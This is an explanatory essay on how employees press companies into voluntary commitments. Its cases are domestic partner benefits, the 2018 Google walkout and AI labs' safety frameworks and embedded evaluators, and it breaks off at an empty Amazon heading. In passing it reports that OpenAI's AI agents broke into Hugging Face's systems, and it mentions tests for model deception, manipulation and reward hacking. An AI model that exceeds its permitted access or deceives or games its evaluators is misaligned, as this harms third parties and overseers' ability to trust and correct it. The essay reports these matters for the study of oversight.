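# How employees press companies into voluntary policy changes, and whether they can win AI safety commitments

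## What employee pressure is and what counts as success

Employee pressure is an attempt by a company's employees to change a policy they lack the authority to change themselves. They may persuade an executive, organise colleagues around a petition or a strike, or threaten to leave. When they win, the usual result is a voluntary commitment, a policy that the law does not require and that the company can usually withdraw. Employees have won commitments on issues as different as health insurance for unmarried partners and work for the armed forces. More recently, staff at artificial intelligence companies have asked for safety commitments, some of which would delay a product and so cause their employer to lose money and market position.

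A company that breaks a voluntary commitment often breaks no law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a developer that releases an AI model without following the protocol in its own safety policy, which may clearly create a risk without violating any existing statute. California, Illinois and New York have since passed AI laws that made some of these commitments mandatory, so the same policy can be a legal duty in one state and voluntary in another. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Wiblin warned that most of these laws would be overridden if Congress stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans and tests, get independent evaluations and report incidents.

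### Who does the pressing

Rank-and-file staff make up most of the people who sign letters, and they do the work that would stop if they refused. Some form an employee network, an organised group that presses for change inside a company, whether or not management recognises the group. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, cites research attributing much of American companies' public support for LGBT rights to employee organisations in highly educated workforces.

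An in-house ally is an executive, board member or senior specialist who supports the employees' demand and has a say in the decision. Allies matter because they can argue for the demand when the decision is being made, whereas a petition can only make it harder to refuse. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade imagines AI staff lobbying for an elected representative on the company's board, who would be an ally with a vote.

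Former employees and job candidates can also press companies. Former employees no longer risk dismissal, although Belfield notes that confidentiality agreements can still keep them quiet. In 2024 several current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter arguing for a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. Job candidates press more quietly, by turning down offers. Wiblin thinks AI companies fear this a good deal, because a company whose own people conclude it is in the wrong will struggle to keep and hire staff.

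### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he asked what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can exit, by quitting or buying elsewhere, or use voice, an attempt to "change, rather than escape from, an objectionable state of affairs". Loyalty is the attachment that keeps some people arguing from inside when they could easily leave.

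A credible threat of exit strengthens voice, because it gives management a reason to listen. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* expresses this in game theory. In the model, exit is costly, and an organisation's leaders can prevent it by choosing a different policy. Voice is costly too, but it earns members a share of the surplus from avoiding exit. Suppose, for example, that a team's departure would cost a company $10 million, and that the smallest concession that would keep the team costs $4 million. Conceding then leaves a surplus of $6 million. Without voice, the team gets only the smallest concession. If it has a part in setting the policy, it can also bargain for some of the surplus, perhaps as a rule with fewer exceptions.

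A threat to leave works only under certain conditions, which the political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder set out in a 2017 model of citizens and governments. The same logic applies to firms. Management must stand to lose more from the departure than from the concession, and the employee must lose less by leaving than the concession is worth to her. A researcher with an offer from a rival can leave with little loss, but management knows that someone whose visa depends on the job cannot.

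Formal models of this kind start with a group that has already organised, although organising is much of the difficulty. People who cannot leave sometimes organise better than people who can, because complaining is their only remedy and they have had years to get to know one another.

Actual exit, however, tends to remove the most critical voices. Hirschman discussed public schools whose dissatisfied parents move their children to private ones. School officials then hear fewer complaints and may well prefer that. Managers may likewise find their jobs easier once the employees who objected loudest have left. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* described an unresolved dispute among AI staff about whether safety-conscious employees should quit in protest or stay and fight. The Coalition Of Concerned AI Staff was already supporting employees interested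 in organising from within.

Many people in the field face this choice. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. It is less certain how much internal criticism a company loses when they leave. The Brookings commentary claims that their replacements often hold similar ideas, but it offers no figures. The political theorist Brian Barry objected to Hirschman that leaving and speaking are separate decisions, so a person can do both. For example, an engineer can resign and publish her reasons.

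### What a demand costs the company

Some demands take a company very little effort to meet. A channel for staff to report concerns needs a form, an inbox and some of an investigator's time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's policy that lets any employee report a suspected breach of the company's safety rules and commits the company to tracking and investigating the report. The assessment still gave the developer only 25% for its "speak-up culture", noting that the policy guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. Those guarantees would be a bigger concession, since they would limit what management could do in a real dispute.

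A new staff benefit has a moderate cost. The company pays it every year, but can estimate the bill in advance and compare it with its recruitment spending. One example is domestic partner benefits, which extend health insurance and similar cover to employees' unmarried partners. Giving up a contract costs more, because the company loses the revenue and may also offend a customer it wants to keep. Google faced such a loss in 2018, when staff opposed Project Maven, its work for the US Department of Defense on classifying drone video.

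Delaying a product usually costs a company the most. The company has already paid to develop it, loses more money every week it goes without sales while competitors carry on, and can't know in advance how long the missing safety work will take.

The ranking is rough, and what matters is the burden management expects. That burden can also change after the company agrees. For example, a reporting channel is a small burden until an employee uses it to send the board evidence against an upcoming launch.

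### What AI labs sell and what they promise

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell subscriptions to chat assistants and charge other businesses by usage for models built into those businesses' own software. According to the Brookings commentary, training a single model can cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which the lab spends before the first sale.

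Release dates matter because the leading products are close substitutes. In *AI #195*, from late November 2026, the AI commentator Mowshowitz described Anthropic's recently released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable on one capability index and trailed it by three points on another. Google had also released new models, and Anthropic was about to go public. A lab that delayed its model by two months in such a market would have to compete with an older one in the meantime.

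Labs also use their models to help build the next generation, so delaying a model's internal use can slow research even if customers notice nothing. A lab can postpone a public release, the internal use of a finished model, or training itself, and each delay has different drawbacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed internal use in proposals he published at the end of November. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that the proposals included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop its successor.

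Most of the safety promises that staff argue about are in a lab's safety framework, its published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. The lab names dangers in advance, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and tests new models for them. If a model reaches a stated level, the lab must have the required safeguards in place, such as tighter security around the model's files, before it goes further. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

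A pause clause is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are missing. It is the part of a framework that can delay a launch. Employees can hardly invoke such a clause if they don't know the test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a provision that could help, under which staff may request a summary of the results and of the internal safety group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information.

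All of this leaves the lab judging its own work. An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who has continuing access to a lab's systems, almost as an employee would. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI named four organisations that would begin this work: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay on site, during which Transluce staff would examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended).

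### Adopted, carried out, lasted

An announcement is the easiest part of a commitment to observe, but it shows little about whether employee pressure succeeded. That pressure can succeed or fail at three separate points: the company has to adopt the policy, carry it out, and keep it. A company adopts a policy when it publicly or formally accepts what employees asked for, which a reader can check by comparing the policy with the employees' demands. It carries the policy out when its practice changes. Scholars of organisations use the term "decoupling" for cases where a policy exists on paper but the work goes on as before.

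A company's practice can fall well short of its promise, as OpenAI's arrangements with its evaluators show. In September 2026 Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compared that promise with the November arrangements. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators may ask to speak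 to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme as valuable work with credible partners but judged that it did not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since OpenAI adopted a policy of outside scrutiny but has only partly carried it out, with much less access than Altman announced.

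Whether a policy lasted is harder to judge, since the answer depends on when one looks. The best time to look is when keeping the promise first hurts the company's interests, because until then there is little evidence of how strong the promise is. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, finds that frontier labs revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one lab weakens its standards, the others face a market incentive to follow. Not every revision weakens a commitment. In the framework quoted earlier, the developer also announces that it will give safety drills a lower priority and continuously test its safeguards instead, which might turn out better or worse. The company did not have to persuade anyone outside it to make this change.

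### Who or what moved the company

Even if a policy passes all of these tests, the employees who asked for it may have had no influence on it. Companies also respond to customers, journalists, investors and regulators, and managers sometimes change their own minds. Showing that the policy came after the employees' request is rarely enough to solve this attribution problem.

The decision to admit outside evaluators has at least five possible explanations. In July, staff at the biggest AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reported the letter as an appeal to the US government to slow AI development. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then promised embedded evaluators, and Altman matched the offer. In late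 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and in November California sued OpenAI over its safety record.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the White House accord. That is much weaker than the article's claim that OpenAI admitted to acting under political pressure. The accord may have shaped the programme, but it cannot have prompted Altman's original promise, because he made that on 12 September and the labs signed the accord on the 29th. Neither the quote nor the dates show whether staff pressure played a part.

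Anthropic's recent delays raise the same difficulty. According to Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. Amodei has confirmed that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of building it, by six weeks. Staff may have caused these delays, but executives who had seen the same test results may equally have reached the same view on their own.

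Sometimes the influences cannot be separated even in principle, because one group works through another. A research summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* recounts that Google workers leaked information about Project Maven to the press, then signed an open letter against it once the stories had appeared. Press coverage and staff protest were parts of one campaign. In the case of police use of facial recognition, the summary says that research by nonprofit groups fuelled public pressure and activism by workers and investors, and that several competing companies then changed their practices.

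A quick response to a single demand can also mislead, even though it seems easier to interpret. Belfield describes how 50 researchers, outsiders rather than employees, announced a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST in April 2018 because they suspected one of its centres of helping to develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. The boycott clearly produced that statement, but the statement was a concession only if KAIST had otherwise intended to do such work.

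The known cases are also a biased sample. Open letters and walkouts leave a public record, but private conversations usually don't, so successes such as a senior engineer talking a vice-president out of a bad idea go uncounted. Quiet failures, such as a request that a manager turned down before it became a petition, also go uncounted and may well be far more common. Well-known cases can show how employees win, but the success rate of publicised campaigns is a poor guide to the odds for someone about to raise a concern for the first time.

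## How employee networks and executive allies won domestic partner benefits

Most working Americans with private health insurance get it through an employer, which usually lets them add a husband or wife to the plan. In the 1980s and 1990s, same-sex couples could not marry in any state, so gay employees couldn't cover their partners and in effect earned less than married colleagues doing the same job. Domestic partner benefits closed that gap, and the first private companies to offer them did so though no law required it.

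Domestic partner benefits spread slowly at first. *Effects of Movements and Opportunities*, by Chuang, Church and Hu, traces them to the Village Voice, a New York newspaper that began offering them in 1982. In 1992, Levi Strauss and Silicon Graphics became the first companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, to offer them. Apple, Harley-Davidson, Microsoft, Oracle and Starbucks followed in 1993. The number of Fortune 500 companies offering the benefits then rose from 28 in 1996 to 263 by June 2006, according to figures from the Human Rights Campaign, a gay rights organisation, reported by CNN Money (2006). By then, 26 of the 27 states that had voted on same-sex marriage had banned it. Social Science Space's *Equal Rights Are Good For Business* (2012) put the share of Fortune 500 companies offering the benefits at 60%.

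### Forming a network

The idea of offering domestic partner benefits commonly came from employees or the personnel department, according to Partners Task Force, an information service for same-sex couples. An employee who asked alone took a considerable risk, because the request revealed that they were gay. Chuang and colleagues describe how Alice McKeage and Rob Matras came out to their employer, Ford, in 1994 and asked it to recognise gay employees as it recognised other staff groups. A year later Ford had an employee network called GLOBE.

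Recruiting members was harder than for most staff groups because organisers could not tell which colleagues might want to join. Many networks kept their membership confidential for this reason. Recognition by management helped because a recognised network could advertise on the company's email and intranet and hold workshops openly. Recognition also brought together people from different departments who would otherwise never have met, some of whom knew how the company decided pay and benefits.

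The sociologist Nicole Raeburn counted two of these networks in the Fortune 1000 in 1980, ten in 1989, 50 in 1994 and 69 in 1998 (figures reported in Githens and Aragon, 2007, *LGBTQ Employee Groups*). None formed between 1981 and 1985, when religious and social conservatives were gaining influence in American politics, and growth was fastest in the years around Bill Clinton's election as president. Raeburn attributes the uneven growth to national politics and to how well the wider gay rights movement was organised, which suggests that employees' ability to organise depended only partly on conditions inside their company.

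Many networks began as informal gatherings of friends and never asked for recognition. Those that did usually had to show that they would be useful to the business, and they acquired an official contact in the personnel or diversity department, who could support the network or supervise it. Some companies forbade recognised groups to lobby executives. Members could then only make what Githens and Aragon call very soft education efforts, such as holding a lunchtime talk, and hope that these would persuade an executive.

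### Selling the issue to management

Once a network existed, its members had to get senior managers to spend time on the subject. Management scholars call this issue selling, a term Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford developed in a 1993 article on middle managers. They reasoned that top managers have far more problems than they can attend to, so someone lower down who wants a decision must first compete for attention. The seller chooses how to describe the issue, whether to attach it to other issues, whom to involve, and whether to raise it privately or in a formal meeting. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* describes a 2001 study in which 42 mid-level managers at a nonprofit hospital recounted their own attempts. It also places issue selling at the earliest stage of change, so a network that did it well could still fail to get the decision it wanted.

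Facts helped networks persuade executives. An executive hearing the proposal for the first time would want to know what it would cost and whether competitors had done it, so networks tried to arrive with answers. Black Enterprise's *Out of the Corporate Closet* advises employees to find someone in their sector who has already won such a change and to show resistant executives the facts from that case. It also warns against leading with partner benefits at a company whose health insurance is poor for everyone, where it suggests gay employees might do better to join colleagues who need better coverage and raise partner benefits as part of that larger case.

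Chuang and colleagues describe how networks also sought out supportive managers and executive sponsors, who could make the group respectable and influence policy directly. Personnel staff were often useful allies too, because they could ask an insurer for a price, which an engineer or a sales clerk could not. Not every company had a willing executive, and later research found that chief executives' political views affected how open their companies were to employee activism.

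Networks usually made a business case to these allies, arguing that the benefit would help the company hire and keep good people, though many members privately cared more about fairness. In 1995, Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully called such employees "tempered radicals", meaning people committed both to their organisation and to a cause at odds with its culture. Githens and Aragon draw on this work to explain why activists framed questions of fairness in business terms even though their main motives went well beyond profit. They note that these employees were in an uncomfortable position because they wanted the company to succeed but objected to how it treated them, and that this ambivalence persisted.

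Advocates tailored their arguments to their audience. In 2002, Douglas Creed, Maureen Scully and John Austin called this the tailoring of "legitimating accounts", in which people take a justification already familiar in the wider culture, such as civil rights, and adapt it to their own workplace. For example, Insight Into Academia's *Same Sex Benefits Can Survive Even in Red States* reports a study of how public universities in conservative states introduced the benefit despite political opposition. The universities emphasized economic competitiveness and keeping staff, which their stakeholders already valued, rather than leading with social justice. The University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss* similarly advises anyone with a proposal to learn the audience's goals, values and knowledge before pitching it.

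Making a good case did not always win employees the benefits. Xerox talked with its gay and lesbian caucus but then decided against coverage because of the cost, according to a newspaper report that Chuang and colleagues collected.

When a network won, others could reuse its work. Gay rights organisations ran conferences where employees from different companies compared what had persuaded their managers, and one of them, Out & Equal, held a workplace summit every year. A Chicago group named Out at Work (or Not) let employees use its hotlines and newsletters to recruit. National organisations published manuals on starting a network. An activist in the late 1990s could therefore begin with a tested argument and a list of companies that had accepted it, which the first employees to ask did not have.

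### Whether the networks made the difference

Raeburn's article *Working It Out* found that most Fortune 1000 companies that adopted domestic partner benefits did so only after pressure from groups of lesbian, gay and bisexual employees. For a related book, *Changing Corporate America from Inside Out* (2004), she surveyed nearly one hundred corporations, some with gay employee networks and some without, interviewed personnel executives and activists, and wrote several case studies. The executives tended to play down or ignore the activists' part in winning the benefits, and said their companies had acted because it made good business sense.

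Comparing companies with and without employee networks gives some evidence of whether the networks led companies to adopt domestic partner benefits, but tolerant management could still explain both.

Chuang and colleagues tackled this problem with a larger sample. They followed 933 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 between 1990 and 2002, and recorded for each year whether a company had a recognised network and whether it started offering the benefit. Their statistical method, a Cox model, estimates how a company's circumstances change the rate at which it adopts a policy, given that it has not adopted it yet:

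h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βXₜ)

Here h(t) is a company's adoption rate in year t, h₀(t) is a baseline shared by all companies, Xₜ is the company's circumstances that year, and β is the weight of each circumstance. The β for having a network was 2.28. Since exp(2.28) is about 9.8, the paper concludes that a company with a network adopted the benefit at nearly ten times the rate of a company without one.

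The ten-fold figure is too high for a typical company. The model lets a network's effect vary with the strength of gay rights organisations in the company's home state, which the study measured by how far donations were concentrated in a few of them. The figure applies only where this measure is zero. At the measure's average value, the paper's coefficients imply a multiple of about six and a half, which is still very large.

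In the fullest version of the model, the effect of a network was not statistically significant. The researchers attributed this to overlap between the variables, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate, and removed four variables to get the version with the ten-fold figure. Companies with sympathetic managers may have been more likely to have networks in the first place, so the researchers also estimated each company's chance of having one and corrected for it. However, every factor they used to predict a network also appears in the main model, so the correction depends heavily on the assumed form of the equations. Sympathetic managers may well account for some of the apparent effect of networks.

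The study's counts also limit how much of the spread networks can explain. It identified 216 companies that had adopted the benefit by the end of 2003, but only 82 where a recognised network had formed before the company adopted it. Even if all 82 later adopted it, they would make up only 38% of adopters. This seems to contradict Raeburn's finding that most companies acted under pressure, but the two studies counted different things. Raeburn included informal groups, and her research covered the earlier years more heavily. Most likely, employees were behind a large share of the early adoptions, and many later adopters had no organised staff pressing them.

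Networks made the biggest difference where they had the least outside help. As donations in a state became more concentrated in a few gay rights organisations, which probably made local campaigning easier to coordinate, the adoption rate at companies with a network fell from about 8.5 times the rate at companies without one to about five times. The researchers had expected strong outside groups to make networks more effective. Apparently, an outside campaign could partly do the networks' job by reducing managers' resistance before any employee approached them.

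### Companies that copied

*Taking Sides*, an earlier study by Chuang, Church and Ophir, identifies three kinds of pressure on companies. Coercive pressure comes from the law, mimetic pressure from the example of other companies, and normative pressure from professional opinion about how a good employer behaves. The law mattered even where it did not require domestic partner benefits. *Do women advance equity* (2016) summarises research showing that companies based in states with anti-discrimination laws were more likely to introduce gay-friendly policies, and that adoption by similar companies raised the likelihood further.

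Companies were more inclined to adopt domestic partner benefits after a company known for resisting employee activism had done so. Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford found this pattern in "The Nixon-in-China Effect" (2008), using the timing of adoptions across the Fortune 500. The title refers to Richard Nixon's 1972 visit to Communist China, which made contact with China respectable because Americans could hardly suspect a longtime anti-communist of being soft on communism. Similarly, when a company known for resisting activists adopted the benefits, its decision suggested that the policy was no longer controversial. Managers learned much less from the same decision by a company with a reputation for giving way to activists, since they could put it down to that company's politics.

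Activists face an awkward choice about which companies to press first, because the companies whose agreement would count most are, by definition, the least likely to yield to their own staff. Winning at a friendlier company is easier and supplies evidence on cost, but it may do little to persuade a conservative board. Briscoe and Safford's *Movement-Led Institutional Change* (2018) argues that the uncertainty facing decision makers changes as a controversial practice spreads, and that this affects which people and networks can influence them. An early adopter of partner benefits could not consult rivals about costs or customers' reactions, whereas by 2003 an executive could ask a counterpart at any of some 200 companies.

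Companies also adopted the benefit faster when other employers' public statements about its practical effects were more favourable. Chuang and colleagues found 274 statements for or against the benefit in 586 articles about it in The New York Times, USA Today and The Wall Street Journal. They labelled each statement practical, such as a claim about recruitment or cost, or moral, such as an appeal to equal pay or family values, and scored how favourable the statements were on a scale from −1 to 1. A shift in other employers' practical statements from evenly balanced to uniformly positive would slightly more than double the rate of adoption. Moral statements had no measurable effect, whether they came from employers or campaigners.

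Health coverage for employees changing gender, a later benefit, spread in a different order. Ghosh (2021) followed 456 Fortune 500 companies from 2008 to 2017 as they decided whether to offer it, and found that the outside movement mostly explained the early adoptions, while activism by insiders and imitation of other companies explained the later ones. The Human Rights Campaign's Corporate Equality Index, which publishes ratings of how companies treat gay and transgender staff, had made this coverage a condition of a good rating. That gave outsiders an influence over companies that nobody had in 1992.

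### Why companies could afford to agree

Partner benefits were a good issue to press a company on, partly because they were cheap. The cost depended on how many people enrolled. Estimates from around 1990 put gay and lesbian employees at between 4% and 17% of the American workforce, but many of them had no partner, had a partner with insurance elsewhere, or did not want their employer to know. If a company with 10,000 employees insured 20,000 people, counting families, and 100 employees added a partner, its health bill would rise by about half a per cent, assuming the newcomers cost as much as everyone else. Managers could not be sure in advance that the cost would be this low, as Xerox's refusal shows, but every company that tried the benefit made the next estimate more reliable.

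Levi Strauss lost no jeans sales when Oracle and Microsoft followed it in offering domestic partner benefits. It may have lost a small advantage in hiring, but it also no longer stood out as a target for critics. A company that delays a product, by contrast, can lose sales to competitors.

The third advantage was in recruitment. Social Science Space cites Cynthia Cordes, a management scholar who argues that gay and lesbian people are a large and talented group of potential employees. Domestic partner benefits gave them a reason to prefer a company that offered them, and perhaps to stay there. The company that paid for the benefits also received the gain, which suited managers. Many safety measures don't reward the company in this way, because they protect people who neither work for it nor buy from it.

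Opponents tried to deter companies from offering the benefit. They called it a special right and an attack on family values, and activists in Texas campaigned against a plant that Apple proposed to build there. In 1996 the Southern Baptist Convention, a large Protestant denomination, organised a boycott of Disney for offering the benefit. Even so, the number of companies offering it rose quickly over the next ten years. Companies therefore probably did not consider the threat of boycotts very serious, although some may have held back because of it without saying so.

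Companies also found it hard to adopt partner benefits on paper only, because an employee would notice if the company refused to cover their partner. They could much more easily neglect the wider aim of making gay employees welcome. In The Advocate's *beyond benefits* (2009), the diversity consultant Brian McNaught described an "enormous gap between corporate policy and corporate culture" and said that partner benefits did not help people get past their fears. An employee who was afraid to be known as gay at work might never claim the benefit, even if the company's policy looked perfect.

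### What the business case gave away

Critics of the business case argue that it lets management decide what counts as a good reason. If employees ask for equal treatment because it is profitable, they have little to say when a manager produces figures showing that it isn't. Xerox gave its caucus this kind of answer. Executives also made later campaigns harder to start, perhaps unintentionally, by insisting that the market had dictated their decisions. Raeburn noticed that current and potential activists then became less motivated to press for change, because it seemed bound to come anyway.

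Briscoe and Safford (2010), in *Employee Affinity Groups*, report that some people dismiss the networks themselves as window dressing, or as a way for employers to co-opt workers who might otherwise seek a stronger voice. The groups have no legal standing to represent anyone, and their relations with management range from hostile to fully co-opted. Githens and Aragon lend this view some support, reporting that when researchers pressed members of employee groups to say what their group had accomplished, some told the story of its founding or named its existence as the main achievement.

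The best reply is that employees used the language of profit without believing that profit was the point, and got what they wanted. The benefits covered a partner's hospital bills whatever reason the company gave for offering them. The newspaper study also suggests that practical arguments moved companies when moral ones did not, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The study measured what appeared in three national papers, not what networks said to executives or which arguments persuaded them, and Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on tactics. It is quite possible that appeals to fairness persuaded the executive ally, who then used the business case to persuade everyone else.

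A network that served only as a support group could still help a campaign. Githens and Aragon point out that meeting others in the same position helps people to persist, which matters when a campaign takes years. Their account also allows for groups that depend less on the company, including union groups and unofficial networks that never ask for its approval. *Organization Change and Social Organizing Strategies* (Githens, 2012) describes formal and informal groups working as a coalition to win partner benefits across a three-campus university system. Such a coalition can include people with and without management's sponsorship.

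### Whether the benefit lasted

The policy lasted and became ordinary at most companies that adopted it, as its continued growth between 1996 and 2012 suggests. The best-known reversal followed a change of ownership. When Mobil, which offered partner benefits, merged in 1999 with Exxon, which did not, the combined company closed Mobil's benefit to new employees but let those already enrolled keep it. ExxonMobil could easily have afforded to keep offering the benefit, so cost is a poor explanation. Mobil's employees had persuaded its earlier management, but the executives now in charge had never agreed to the policy, and no contract or law obliged them to keep it.

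The Supreme Court removed the original reason for the benefit in 2015, when Obergefell v. Hodges made same-sex marriage legal throughout the country. Employers could then reason that couples who wanted coverage were free to marry. The law professor Nancy Polikoff had already raised this problem in *What Marriage Equality Arguments Portend for Domestic Partner Employee Benefits* (2013). The ruling's effect depended largely on how an employer had defined a partner. Many domestic partnership laws also extended benefits to unmarried couples of different sexes, as the Human Rights Campaign (2015) noted in a brief on cities' policies. Those couples had always been able to marry, so the ruling did not change the reasons for covering them. If a company's policy covered only same-sex couples, the company could end it and claim, with some justice, that it had kept its promise of equal treatment.

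The recent retreat from diversity policies is a different kind of test, because many of the companies involved are responding to political pressure. Harley-Davidson, one of the earliest adopters, and Ford, where McKeage and Matras once risked their jobs, both announced in 2024 that they would stop taking part in the Corporate Equality Index. Leaving a rating is a much smaller step than cancelling health insurance, which would take a valuable benefit from identifiable employees and give them an obvious grievance. But leaving does remove one of the outside checks that had made it harder for a company to weaken its policies quietly.

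## Petitions, walkouts and shareholder resolutions at Google and Amazon

Google employees could once change company policy through private negotiation. In 2010 Liz Fong-Jones and other staff representatives drafted a petition against requiring people to use their real names on Google Plus, the company's new social network. They argued that the rule would endanger vulnerable users, such as gay and transgender people, and Google dropped it after a long series of talks. In the Los Angeles Times' *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists* (2019), Fong-Jones said that management and employees had trusted each other enough to "bargain behind closed doors".

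By 2018 much of that trust had gone, and Google staff began to make their demands in public. So did employees at Amazon, which had no long history of open activism. The new campaigns relied on embarrassing executives, which the networks that won partner benefits had mostly tried to avoid.

### How open pressure builds

An open campaign usually starts when employees learn of something that angers many of them at once. At Google, this happened in October 2018, when employees learned that the board had approved a $90 million payout to Andy Rubin, a former executive, despite finding a subordinate's claims of sexual misconduct against him credible. Staff were already unhappy about Project Maven and a censored search engine for China, but Google had kept both projects unusually secret. The payout was easier to understand, and some employees had seen or suffered misconduct themselves.

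Colleagues who share the grievance then have to find one another. Claire Stapleton, who worked at Google's video site YouTube, suggested taking action in an email to an internal mailing list where women discussed their experiences at the company. She and a few others opened a shared document for their concerns and demands. The walkout followed within days, partly because Google had given the organisers these tools. By contrast, the gay employees who came out to Ford in 1994 had needed a year to get a network.

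A petition shows how many employees share a complaint. Early signatures make later ones safer, since a company can punish one critic much more easily than several thousand. The press then carries the complaint to customers, investors and politicians. Belfield argues that large technology companies are especially sensitive to this publicity because they generally sell to the public.

Finally, a walkout or shareholders' meeting gives management a deadline. Executives can leave a petition unanswered for months, but they have to decide before a walkout or meeting whether to offer something. A one-day walkout may do the company very little harm, so it is weak under the definition of bargaining power Belfield uses, the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree. It mostly works as a warning of what might follow, such as resignations, a longer strike or months of bad publicity.

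### The Google walkout

On 1 November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees and contractors around the world walked out. The organisers had posted five demands on Instagram, and a week after the walkout Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, committed to several of the changes (Fortune, 2018). The Los Angeles Times' *The Google walkout* (2019) compared the demands with what Google had done a year later. The table splits the first demand in two because Google responded differently to each part.

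| Demand | Google's response by November 2019 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| End forced arbitration for everyone, including temporary workers and contractors | Made arbitration optional for individual sexual harassment and assault cases, then for all full-time employees | For full-time employees only |
| Let employees bring a colleague to every meeting with the personnel department | Agreed, but each colleague may do this only twice a year | Partly |
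| End inequality in pay and opportunity, and share pay data by race, gender and ethnicity | Restated its diversity goals and promised to consider diverse candidates for most senior posts; gave no answer on pay data | No |
| Publish a detailed report on sexual harassment | Agreed to a report for staff only | Partly |
| Create a clear, anonymous way for employees and contractors worldwide to report misconduct | Promised to look into a new process and set up a team for complaints; left contractors to their own firms' procedures | Partly |
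| Have the chief diversity officer answer to the chief executive, and put an employee on the board | Left the officer's position unchanged; gave no answer on the board seat | No |

The biggest gain concerned forced arbitration, which requires employees to take disputes with their employer to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Two of the organisers, Tanuja Gupta and Vicki Tardif, believed it let Google conceal harassment cases. Google's first offer covered only sexual harassment and assault. In December, organisers called that response insufficient and asked the rest of the technology industry to end the practice too, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2018).

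Gupta and Tardif's group then spent its free time running phone banks and lobbying Congress for a bill to ban forced arbitration nationwide. Gupta was due to present the bill at a press conference with members of Congress, which in effect set a second deadline for Google. In February 2019, days before the event, Google ended forced arbitration for all full-time employees.

A company can grant a demand and still weaken it, as Google did with the right to bring a colleague to personnel meetings. Each colleague may attend only two meetings a year, a limit Google said was meant to avoid overburdening people. Three employees told the Los Angeles Times that the colleague also may not ask questions. Veena Dubal, a labour lawyer, objected that two meetings never resolve a complaint, so an employee has to start again with someone new and ends up feeling alone.

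Google would probably have relaxed arbitration for harassment claims within a few years even without the walkout, because the #MeToo movement was pressing every large employer to deal with the subject. But Google made its offer within a week of the walkout, and the movement alone can't easily explain that speed. The wider change owes more to the employees. The Los Angeles Times counted Google among the first technology companies to make it, so Google was not simply copying its rivals. Belfield writes that the walkout "contributed to" the end of forced arbitration for full-time staff, which seems about right, since the bill in Congress and the publicity around it also played a part.

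Several of the people who led protests left Google within a year. Stapleton said the company had demoted her, and Meredith Whittaker said it had told her that her role would change significantly. Both left in mid-2019. Irene Knapp, a senior software engineer, left that September and also alleged retaliation. Google declined to discuss individuals but denied retaliating against anyone and said it often reassigns staff as its business needs change.

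Fong-Jones's departure shows how far Google's attitude had shifted. In 2013 and 2016 the company gave her awards, with extra shares, for her internal activism. When she resigned in early 2019, it pressed her to leave a month earlier than she had planned and let her receive some of her shares early as severance. Those shares were worth $90,000, which she put into a fund for striking workers and victims of retaliation.

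Google also made another walkout harder to organise. In August 2019 it issued guidelines discouraging political discussion on internal channels, and moderators of some large mailing lists asked members to discuss politics elsewhere. The company said employees had asked for clearer rules, and some may have. But the change affected the lists that Stapleton and her colleagues had used to find one another.

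The protests did no visible damage to the business. Google's parent company, Alphabet, set records for quarterly revenue and profit in the following year. In April 2019 it reported that its workforce had grown by more than 20% in twelve months, although more than half of that period came before the walkout. Executives elsewhere could reasonably have concluded that their companies would survive a protest of this size.

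### Amazon's climate campaign

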